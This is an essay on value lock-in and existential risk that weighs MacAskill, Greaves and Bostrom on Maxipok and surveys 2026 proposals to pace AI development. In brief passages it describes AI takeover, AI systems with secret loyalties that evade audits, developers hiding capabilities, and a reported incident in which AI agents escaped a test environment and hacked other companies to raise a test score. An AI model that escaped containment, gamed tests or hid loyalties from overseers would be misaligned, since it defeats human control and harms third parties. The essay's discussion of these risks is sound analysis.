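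MacAskill points out that designing the next generation could fix a society's values even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones accept new ideas. If morality advances in the same way, parents and companies that gave new minds only the prevailing opinions could stop that progress, even if they meant well.

People might also permanently modify their own minds. A religious believer could remove their own ability to doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. Others might do the same because their neighbours expected it. Self-modification is most dangerous when powerful people do it, especially if they no longer die.

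Neither method is available today, and Hanson's objection applies to both. A designer has to predict how a mind will behave after centuries of experience, and the meaning of a belief might change even if no argument overturns it.

### Would the effects fade?

Sceptics argue that the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade, as those of most historical events seem to. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, builds two simple models to test this objection to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains that later events might nullify an action by destroying what it saved or by producing the same result without it.

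Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that ends the effect of an earlier action. The effect then lasts 1,000 years on average. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the world is more stable and the true rate is 1 in a million. The average rises to almost 11,000 years, and about 91 percent of it comes from the 1 percent chance of a more stable world.

Tarsney reaches a mixed conclusion for this kind of reason. The case for longtermism looks strong if we simply choose whatever has the highest expected value. But on some plausible assumptions, that case depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and many people think it unreasonable to base decisions on such small probabilities.

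A future lock-in could stop the effects of earlier events from fading. Suppose the influence of some event halves every 50 years. If society's values become fixed after 50 years, half of that influence remains and may last for millions of years, but if they become fixed after 500 years, only about 0.1 percent remains. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States could have an extremely lasting effect if their country wins the race to build superintelligent AI and uses AGI to enforce a constitution based on their ideas.

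MacAskill also argues that sceptics should apply their doubts to human extinction, which many of them treat as the one event with predictable lasting effects. If people died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and that if none did, there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle our part of space. On these guesses, extinction would leave our part of space empty no more than about 25 percent of the time. Sceptics who claim that extinction is much worse than that suggests have to say that a human civilisation would be better than the one that replaced it, which is the kind of long-range comparison they say nobody can make.

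This is a good argument against treating extinction as a special case, but it does not show that people can predict which actions would improve the distant future. A sceptic could become doubtful about extinction too. According to Harris's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *The scope of longtermism*, an action might have no lasting effects, or it might have lasting effects that we cannot predict. If an action has a 55 percent chance of doing some amount of good for ever and a 45 percent chance of doing as much harm for ever, its expected benefit is only a tenth of that amount.

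MacAskill nevertheless expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a personal judgement. Even if nobody can tell how to improve the distant future, a group could still fix society's course permanently, perhaps without knowing what the results would be.

### A society that changes within limits

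A society can keep changing and still be locked in. Suppose the workshop signs an unbreakable contract that allows it to have at most one of its three changes in place at a time. It can move between 000, 100, 010 and 001 forever, but it can never reach 111 or score above 6. A visitor who came every year might still think it was constantly reforming itself.

An AI institution could limit a society in the same way. It might permit elections, new music and scientific discoveries, and prevent only changes to the constitution. MacAskill's example of a society that keeps changing within a narrow range is a boom-and-bust economy. A range that is wide at first can also exclude most of the good outcomes.

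Competition could narrow a society's possible futures without any ruler deciding to do so. Karnofsky distinguishes a future in which governments fix whatever they like from one in which societies keep competing. In the second, the most ambitious and aggressive beings might come to occupy most of the galaxy and do little except fight for resources. Governments would rise and fall, but life would still be predictable. Hanson accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but thinks powerful central institutions would make them converge much sooner.

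Evidence that some things will keep changing therefore does not rule out lock-in. Karnofsky's third possibility is a future that stays truly unpredictable, and people might have to protect that unpredictability with rules that preserve some diversity.

### An optimum for whom?

A manager who accepts only improvements would never keep the workshop at 110, where the score is 5, because one more change would raise the score to 10, but an armed guard could keep it there indefinitely by blocking that change. Similarly, an institution with enough power could hold a society at a point that nobody would have reached by accepting only improvements.

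The arrangement might still be best for the rulers, at least while they are alive and want the same things. If they die or change their minds, the AI systems could continue to enforce the original plan. The society would then be optimal only in the sense that it follows that plan as closely as possible. Whether this is good for anyone depends on whether the AI systems have interests of their own that obeying the plan satisfies.

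Even a fair agreement could fix a society's course for good. Suppose two countries would each get a payoff of 1 from a war, and they sign a treaty that gives them 5 each. They build AI systems to enforce it, and they design the systems so that neither country can persuade them to change the terms, because otherwise each would fear that the other would cheat. A century later, a new technology would allow both countries to get 8 under a different treaty. Unlike the two firms with the old document format, which could solve their problem by agreeing to switch on the same day, these countries could agree completely and still be unable to change anything, because the AI systems would keep enforcing the old treaty.

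## Is a locked-in future a distinct kind of catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the idea, meant it to include some futures in which people survive, such as a permanent global dictatorship. If the idea covers every lock-in that matters, a separate category for lock-in adds little. But if it leaves out lock-ins that are harmful without being drastic, people who use it to set priorities could overlook them.

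### What the usual categories include

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. He defined them in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has almost as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | An engineered disease kills everyone |
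| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Survivors of a nuclear war never rebuild an advanced civilisation |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can repair | A cruel regime uses mature technology to rule for ever |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them | A flourishing civilisation destroys itself in a war between star systems |

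Ord's simpler list consists of extinction, collapse without recovery, and unrecoverable dystopia. He describes all three as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". On this description, extinction is also a lock-in, because it leaves only futures without people. But not every lock-in is an existential catastrophe, since a society could also lock in something harmless or good.

Ord's dystopias differ in how many of their inhabitants want them, and the EA Forum's entry gives examples. Some inhabitants, usually the rulers, want an enforced dystopia like the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, such as the society with two rules that the writer Scott Alexander imagines: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this, but anyone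 who stops alone will be killed, so they remain at an equilibrium that is bad for all of them, like the crews that overfished their lake.

A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want. Bostrom's example is a world in which people hand over more and more of life to digital minds that turn out to have no conscious experience. The result might be a technologically advanced civilisation with no conscious beings in it. This would be a catastrophe under many moral theories, but someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might disagree, because nobody in that world could suffer.

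### A comfortable dead end

Everyone on Earth might one day live as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, and life might then never get any better. This is permanent stagnation in Bostrom's scheme if technology has stopped short of maturity. A society that reached maturity and then settled for the same comfortable life is harder to classify, because few people would call it dismal.

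For Ord, whether a locked-in future counts as a dystopia depends on how much of the attainable value it has lost. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi estimate that people could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. A classical utilitarian measures value by adding up the happiness of everyone who ever lives. If each system could support as many good lives as Earth, a civilisation that stayed at home would have about 1 part in 10^22 of the value it could have had. Someone who cares only about how well the average person lives might think it had lost almost nothing.

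People who work on existential risk disagree about such cases too. In an online discussion of Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one contributor doubted that losing a small chance of an enormously better future should count as a catastrophe. Another replied that the term normally includes getting stuck without further progress, even if billions live good lives.

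### How drastic is drastic?

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves tries to make the definition precise. Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and the fraction is measured against the expected value that an immediate, painless extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90 percent as a "large fraction" but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable.

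The choice of threshold can determine whether a comfortable dead end counts as a catastrophe. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, so its expected value is 60. If a regime then takes over and fixes the future at 20, the expected value falls by 67 percent, which is a catastrophe by the 50 percent standard but not by the 90 percent one.

"Potential" is also unclear. The table shows the result under each of three readings, assuming the regime leaves a 1 percent chance of escape to the future worth 100.

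| Meaning of "potential" | Before the takeover | After it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best future still possible | 100 | 100 | none |
| Expected value | 60 | 20.8 | 65% |
| Expected value if everyone acts as well as possible | 100 | 100 | none |

Greaves rejects the reading based on the best possible future because hardly any future becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a very unlikely quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. The reading based on ideal behaviour fails because rulers who acted as well as possible would give up power, so it misses the danger that they won't. The remaining reading is the one based on expected value.

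On this reading, whether a takeover qualifies can depend on how likely observers already thought the better future was, which is awkward. If they had put that chance at 2 percent, the expected value would have been 21.6, and the same takeover would remove only about 4 percent of it. A slow decline might therefore never include an event that qualifies. If a civilisation loses 10 percent of its remaining prospects 20 times in a row, it ends up with 12 percent of what it had, though no single step was drastic. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI a little at a time, could follow this pattern.

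### The Maxipok rule

Bostrom suggested that people who want to do the most good for the world should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok.

Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) supports the rule. Each year of delay in settling space means fewer good lives are lived there, but safety matters far more than speed. If the opportunity will last a billion years, a one-year delay wastes a billionth of it, while raising the risk of losing it altogether by 1 percentage point is as bad as a delay of 10 million years.

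This argument compares safety with speed. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, points out that it leaves out other ways of changing humanity's trajectory, meaning how civilisation develops over the long term and how good it is at each point. For instance, the framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote has been hard to change since. Beckstead accepts that preventing extinction is worth more than making the future a millionth better. But a smaller problem can still deserve more effort if it is easier to solve or fewer people are working on it.

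Bostrom replied that the definition already covers many of these changes, because getting permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" is an existential catastrophe. He also warned against making the rule more accurate by making it vaguer, since this eventually leads to the advice to "do what is best". But he accepted that the concept is less useful if many futures are about equally plausible and range continuously from bad to good.

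### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Compared with doing nothing useful, the action adds

(P with action − P without) × K without + P with action × (K with action − K without)

The part before the plus sign, which they call existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest, which they call trajectory impact, comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

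In the main example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. Governments can remove the danger by forming a strong world government, but that government would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control.

| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction this century | 1% | 0% |
| Value of the future if people survive | 1 | 0.95 |
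| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so forming the government makes the future worse by 0.04. Anyone who followed Maxipok would form it anyway, because a 5 percent loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

The example shows that the rule can give bad advice, but its numbers are invented. The world government would be the better choice if the extinction risk were above 5 percent. It would also be better if the damage had less than a 20 percent chance of being permanent and would otherwise fade quickly. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether a political arrangement can be as permanent as extinction.

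Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* adds that humanity may be closer to the maximum chance of survival than to the best future it could achieve if it survives. If people have an 80 percent chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10 percent of the possible value, the expected value is 8 percent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, while tripling the value achieved after survival would raise it to 24 percent. These figures are illustrative, and they show how much room there is for improvement without measuring how hard it would be to achieve.

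### Are futures all or nothing?

Maxipok would be safe if every future were either nearly worthless or extremely good, a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. If every future scored either below 2 or above 95 out of 100, raising a future from 96 to 98 would hardly matter, and the only important task would be to reach the upper group. MacAskill and Assadi examine three defences of Dichotomy and reject them all.

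Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. On this view, the best course has a wide basin of attraction, so a society good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would probably go on to achieve 90 percent.

An immortal dictator could lock in a bad future, because such a ruler might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Competition between societies might also push them all in one direction, but future people would probably understand those pressures and could cooperate to resist them.

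A more sophisticated argument for convergence starts from the idea that the satisfaction we get from spending on ourselves tends to level off, but the good we can do for others may not. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 20√x + 0.1y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. If they have 1,000 units to spend, they spend everything on themselves. If they have 1 million, they spend 10,000 on themselves and the other 99 percent on doing good, even though they care about it only weakly. If future people are enormously rich, perhaps most of their resources will go to good causes.

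But other desires may not level off either. Someone might want to collect as many star systems as possible, or to build endless temples to a favourite god. One person who wants to be the richest alive needs only so much wealth, but several people who want this can compete without limit. The argument gives us more reason to expect that people will spend vast wealth on their ideals, but even people who sincerely want to do good may be wrong about what is good.

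The value of a future may be bounded, and most surviving civilisations may come close to the limit. One version of this view calculates value from the world's total wellbeing, W, using a function that levels off, such as tanh(W). A future with a wellbeing of 1 then has 76 percent of the maximum value, one with 2 has 96 percent, and one with 3 has 99.5 percent, so even a civilisation a billion times larger could add only the remaining half a percent.

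Common sense gives this view some support. If a hundred billion people were living free, happy and peaceful lives on a restored Earth and beyond, few of us would accept a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better.

However, the limit would have to lie in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it but high enough that the world has not nearly reached it already. What we ought to do would also depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians or distant aliens were, because their wellbeing counts towards the total. If that total is already huge, people can change it only slightly, and over such small changes the curve is almost a straight line, so believing in a limit would make little difference to how someone acted.

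Bad futures cause the most trouble for this defence. Even if ten times as many happy people are not ten times as good, ten times as many people in agony may well be ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future of mass torment that someone could gamble on ending. If the gamble succeeds, everyone dies painlessly before the torment begins, and if it fails, there are ten times as many victims. On this view of suffering, the gamble is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. (The essay's own figure, below 10 percent, seems to swap the two probabilities.)

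If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, bad futures can always be worse, so futures do not divide neatly into two groups. Humanity's survival could then be bad on average if the chance that someone will fill the reachable universe with suffering is more than about 1 in 10^22. Someone who holds this view might therefore favour extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok's supporters want.

"Extremity of the best" is the possibility that the best use of matter and energy is at least a thousand times better than nearly anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call the best possible product "valorium". On this view, a civilisation that makes valorium has an extremely good future, and every other civilisation achieves almost nothing by comparison.

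The evidence comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their next most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and heaviness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way.

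MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Preferring the safe option implies that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than the best moments of one's life. But we may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and we did not evolve to be happy. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, which seems right.

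Even if valorium exists, several groups may divide the stars. If the groups that make valorium own 30 percent of the stars, the future is worth about 30 percent of the maximum, and that share could be any other percentage. This is the paper's best argument against Dichotomy, though it works better for a few large groups than for many small ones. If each of 10,000 equal groups independently had a 50 percent chance of making valorium, almost every surviving future would be worth between 49 and 51 percent of the maximum, and futures would again fall into two clear kinds. In practice, groups that shared a culture or an AI system would not choose independently, and anyone who influenced that culture could shift the outcome for all of them.

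MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of outcomes should expect a mixture, which includes many middling futures. A defender of Dichotomy could answer that it should dominate the mixture because more is at stake if it is true. But by the same reasoning, even less likely hypotheses with higher stakes could dominate Dichotomy. Suppose we think there is a 90 percent chance that the best use of resources is 10 times better than a typical one, a 9 percent chance that it is 1,000 times better, and a 0.9 percent chance that it is 100,000 times better. These possibilities contribute 9, 90 and 900 to the average, and if the pattern continues, each less likely possibility contributes more than the last.

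### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The case against Dichotomy is strong, but it may refute a more demanding claim than Bostrom made. MacAskill and Assadi test a version of Maxipok in which, for the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at preventing existential catastrophe. Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb. One world-government case can refute a universal claim, but a rule of thumb with a few exceptions is still worth using if it works better than the alternatives.

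Defenders of Maxipok can also make a weaker claim than Dichotomy, which is that perhaps most lock-ins that make the future worse would destroy more than nine-tenths of its value. Those lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes, so someone following Maxipok would be trying to prevent them anyway. How well this defense works depends on how common such severe lock-ins are, which nobody knows. Suppose ten lock-ins are equally likely. If eight would each destroy 95 percent of the future's value and the other two would each destroy 30 percent, the severe ones account for 93 percent of the expected loss. If two are severe and eight are mild, the severe ones account for 44 percent, and someone following Maxipok would overlook most of the expected loss.

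Maxipok also has a practical advantage. Rival governments can agree that nobody should kill everyone on Earth, but will find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last. Anyone who proposes to improve lock-ins has to take a position on that, and others may reasonably suspect their motives.

### What the estimates rest on

MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They suggest that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Lowering extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would change it by about that much.

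MacAskill's earlier estimate for Forethought was that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. Suppose futures score between 0 and 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 30. An event that removed a third of the variance might be like a coin toss that decided whether we should expect a future worth about 67 or one worth about 33. Most of the uncertainty would remain, but the future's expected value would be about twice as high after one result as after the other.

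The one-third figure rests partly on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which in 2025 put the chance of AGI at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. MacAskill also thinks advanced AI would more likely than not cause explosive technological progress, and that someone would then be fairly likely to use it to entrench their power, since rulers have so often tried to. These are reasons to take lock-in seriously, but MacAskill does not calculate the one-third figure from them.

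In a reply to Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill estimated a less than 1 percent chance that some event before 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50 percent chance that some event will meaningfully affect the long-term value of the civilisation that began on Earth, though the chance is lower if the effect also has to be predictable.

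The first of those estimates is so low because MacAskill expects that after an AI takeover, an AI civilisation would settle the stars and some people would probably survive. Present-day civilisation uses about 1 part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so AI systems could keep humans alive with a tiny share of those resources if even a few of them cared slightly about doing so. If people died out from a disease, another species might eventually build a civilisation. Other participants in the discussion were less confident. One asked whether the estimate allowed for new technologies that could make the world much easier to destroy.

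The two estimates also measure different things. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 1 percent. A 50 percent chance of a "meaningful" change might mean a larger or smaller expected loss, or possibly none if the change is as likely to be good as bad. To set priorities, we would need to know how much people can influence each outcome.

MacAskill also reported a survey of 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. They ranked the concentration of human power through AI first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. The sample was tiny and may not have been representative. The ranking is some evidence of what these specialists worry about, but very little evidence of how large the risks are.

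### Cause, harm, visibility and remedy

Lock-in and extinction often have the same causes. Misaligned AI could kill everyone or rule them, and a dictator who gave an AI system control of the army might make both outcomes more likely. But lock-in can also come from measures that protect people from extinction, as in the world-government case, or from many small changes without any disaster. Someone who watched only for weapons and accidents could miss these causes.

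Extinction and a bad lock-in are also losses on the same scale when measured by expected value, and the lock-in can be anything from trivial to worse than extinction. A temporary harm can be just as large. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them, after which they die and life returns to normal. With enough victims, this is as bad as extinction, but nothing stays locked in. Lock-in is therefore distinctive more for how long the harm lasts than for how large it is.

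A clearer difference is that people could live in a locked-in future for centuries without knowing it. They may fail to foresee extinction, but they could not go on living unaware that it had happened. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly uses AI to make itself permanent. A resistance movement forms, and people might go on hoping for centuries. If they think there is a 10 percent chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth 100 if they overthrow it and 0 if they can't, they will estimate the future's expected value at 90. Their estimate would drop to 0 if they discovered the truth, but the discovery would not have caused the loss. Greaves prefers definitions that place the catastrophe at the takeover, even though nobody outside the inner circle could have recognised it then. If the regime had also shaped its subjects' values,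 they might not regard the truth as bad news even if they learned it.

Extinction also leaves nobody to reverse it, whereas people living under a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of collapse can try to raise that chance. Greaves still counts such a regime as an existential catastrophe, because a small chance of escape makes up for very little of the loss.

Preventing lock-in may also require different work from preventing extinction. Beckstead contrasts targeted projects, such as stopping an asteroid, with broad ones, such as improving education or political institutions. Broad work may be better for preventing lock-in, because nobody can foresee all the ways a society might go slightly but permanently wrong. But it is hard to tell whether broad work succeeds, and Bostrom points out that such work might be a good way to prevent extinction too.

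### The case for putting extinction first

Hutchinson finds it extremely hard to believe that anything we do now could predictably affect the world in trillions of years, with the clear exception of human extinction. Advanced AI might help a dictator stay in power, but it would also bring very fast technological change, which has often upset earlier plans. Hutchinson accepts some reasons for paying more attention to concentrated power. AI systems understand human goals better than many people had expected, and AI is improving slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to use it, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. But researchers may also have turned to the topic for poorer reasons, such as following one another or joining a coalition that finds dictatorship easier to discuss than extinction.

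This is a reasonable defence of working on extinction, but it supports a narrower aim than Maxipok. As MacAskill and Assadi point out, if only extinction has lasting effects, we should simply maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives. Preventing an AI takeover would then no longer be a priority, because AI systems that replaced us would probably continue such a civilisation. Anyone who prefers a human future to an AI one is already comparing two civilisations, so they cannot easily refuse to compare a world led by the United States with one led by China. They could reply that the gap between human and AI values is likely to be much wider, and so easier to judge.

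Survival may not be permanent either. If humanity faced a constant 1 percent risk of extinction per century, it would last about 10,000 years on average, so preventing extinction today would not secure trillions of years. To last that long, humanity would have to bring the risk close to zero and keep it there. Settling many star systems might achieve this, but one participant in the discussion of Hutchinson's post noted that it could also preserve the settlers' ideas and social structures. The people most confident that preventing extinction has permanent effects therefore have some reason to expect that other changes could have permanent effects too.

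Preventing extinction still has the strongest claim to priority where the numbers are similar. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, while people often disagree about which lasting institutions would be harmful. Efforts to prevent extinction are therefore less likely to turn out to be a mistake.

### If the far future counts for little

Much of this debate assumes that people trillions of years from now matter as much as we do. An EA Forum post, *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus on astronomical waste*, points out that concern about extinction and collapse makes sense on many more moral theories than concern about a civilisation that stops improving. It suggests discussing the two concerns separately.

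Suppose someone values each year 1 percent less than the one before. A permanent dictatorship that began today would be about 15 percent worse than one that lasted 200 years, and a permanent one that began 300 years from now would matter about 5 percent as much as one that began today. This person would think permanence makes a dictatorship only a little worse, but would still consider one in their own lifetime a disaster.

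Some philosophers think we have no duty to bring happy people into existence, and so may not consider painless extinction enormously bad. Greaves notes that even they are likely to treat a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, because of the people who would live under it.

People who care only about those alive today can also reach the same conclusion about the world-government case. A 1 percent risk of extinction spread evenly over a century would shorten the life of someone with 50 years left by about six weeks on average. If the government made that person's life 5 percent worse, that would be like losing two and a half years. But a comfortable dead end would trouble people with this view much less, unless it stopped medical research that they or their children might need.

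## Can the future be kept open, and at what cost?

People who disagree about how bad a lock-in would be might still want to avoid entering one by accident. Most proposals for preventing this would postpone irreversible decisions, divide power so that no group can make such decisions alone, or give people time to work out what they want. Each has drawbacks, and some would need permanent rules of their own.

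### Putting a decision off

In Forethought's paper against Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi suggest several ways to delay a lock-in. One is a reauthorisation clause, under which a law or treaty lapses on a set date unless renewed. They recommend such clauses particularly for agreements on digital rights and space resources.

An ordinary treaty stays in force when its members disagree, but one with an expiry clause lapses unless they agree to renew it. Suppose 20 countries can act only unanimously, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. They have only a 12 percent chance of changing an ordinary treaty that nearly all of them have come to dislike, and the same chance of renewing an expiring treaty that nearly all of them like. Renewal by majority vote would avoid both problems, but powerful countries rarely let a majority of others bind them.

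When an agreement comes up for renewal, its members can also decide to make it permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. That may well have been wise, but a clause of this kind guarantees only one more decision, and if a group has seized control in the meantime, that group will make it.

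MacAskill and Assadi also propose a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring its resources. If the first division of the stars is likely to be the last, a ban would stop whoever had the best rockets at the time from permanently taking the largest share. If, as Bostrom estimates, a year's delay wastes a billionth of the opportunity, a century-long ban would waste only a ten-millionth.

Enforcement would be much harder. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but any member can withdraw with a year's notice, and a country that broke a ban early might keep what it took. A known end date would also give everyone a reason to prepare for a race on that day. The ban would therefore help only if countries used the time to agree on how to share space.

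### Slowing AI development

MacAskill and Assadi would also consider delaying AGI, for instance through international limits on computing power. In 2026, employees, company leaders and governments began to discuss slowing AI, mostly because they feared losing control of it.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

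The signatories want the option to slow AI development if more time is needed, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They fear that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Their stated reason is control, though someone worried about lock-in might want the same tools.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given country, or anywhere, build AIs above a specified level of capability. Enforcing a pacing rule depends on measuring capability reliably, because a developer could evade the rule by hiding what a model can do.

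No company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who each gain by racing, whatever the others do, like the two crews that overfished their lake. If that is right, the companies need someone to enforce an agreement. But if each company would slow down once it was sure the others had, they are more like the two firms with the old document format, and good inspections might be enough.

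Events in July offer a little evidence that a company can pause training on its own, at least briefly. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further than the July statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to include five things:

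- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- independent evaluators who work inside the companies
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the last of these would require companies to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

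The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei says helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems.

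The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the point of greatest danger. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

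Even those totals are too high if the previous model continues the research during the wait. If it works half as fast as the new one, a 14-day wait delays progress by only seven days.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports audits and evaluators but doubts that the rules would be effective. A company could write risk reports that satisfied the law but changed nothing, and evaluators have not received all the access that employees have. US Congressman Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control.

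The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asks for control more than delay. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls on all nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. He says people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, and independent experts should check their work. He also wants AI to serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors", and hopes that the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester Compact" on this in 2027. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, which is a serious obstacle because so many of the leading companies are American.

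Human control of AI would not be enough to keep the future open, because a dictator with perfectly obedient AI systems would meet that condition. Burnham also demands that elected governments shape the technology, which does more to rule out that outcome.

### Dividing power

MacAskill and Assadi would like the institutions that govern AGI to distribute power so that no single country or company dominates. A group that wanted to permanently settle everyone's future would then have to persuade or defeat the others, and societies that took different paths could learn from one another's mistakes.

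However, power can be divided formally but not in practice. If a country's ministries, army and courts all relied on AI systems that secretly served one person, that person might take over before anyone noticed. Researchers have proposed auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties before deployment, but testers will struggle to find a loyalty that affects a system's behaviour only in rare situations.

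Dividing power can also spread dangerous abilities. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have done good or a mixture of good and harm, but a future one might by default destroy the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. If people had been able to make them at home, few cities might have survived. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger.

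Suppose 10,000 groups could each build a weapon capable of ending civilisation, and each has a 1 in 1 million chance of using it in any year. The risk is then about 1 percent a year, or 63 percent over a century. If only ten groups could build the weapon, the risk over a century would be about 0.1 percent. But those ten would have enormous power over everyone else, and keeping the number that low might require something like the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example. Bostrom accepts that the same powers could make tyranny more likely.

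The conflict is less severe where governments can control a weapon without controlling a society. Many countries guard nuclear material closely and still hold free elections. Inspectors who answered to several governments and could enter only laboratories and computing centres would have little control over how people lived. This works less well as dangerous work becomes easier to hide. If people could build the weapon at home, inspectors would have to search homes too.

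### Time to reflect

*What is existential security*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes Ord's three-step plan for humanity: make the risk of existential catastrophe low and keep it low, then decide what kind of future it wants, and only then try to achieve it. Ord calls the second step the long reflection. In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, he imagines people "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us". An early description in *Quotes about the long reflection* allows thousands of years for this before any irreversible step, such as spreading to the stars.

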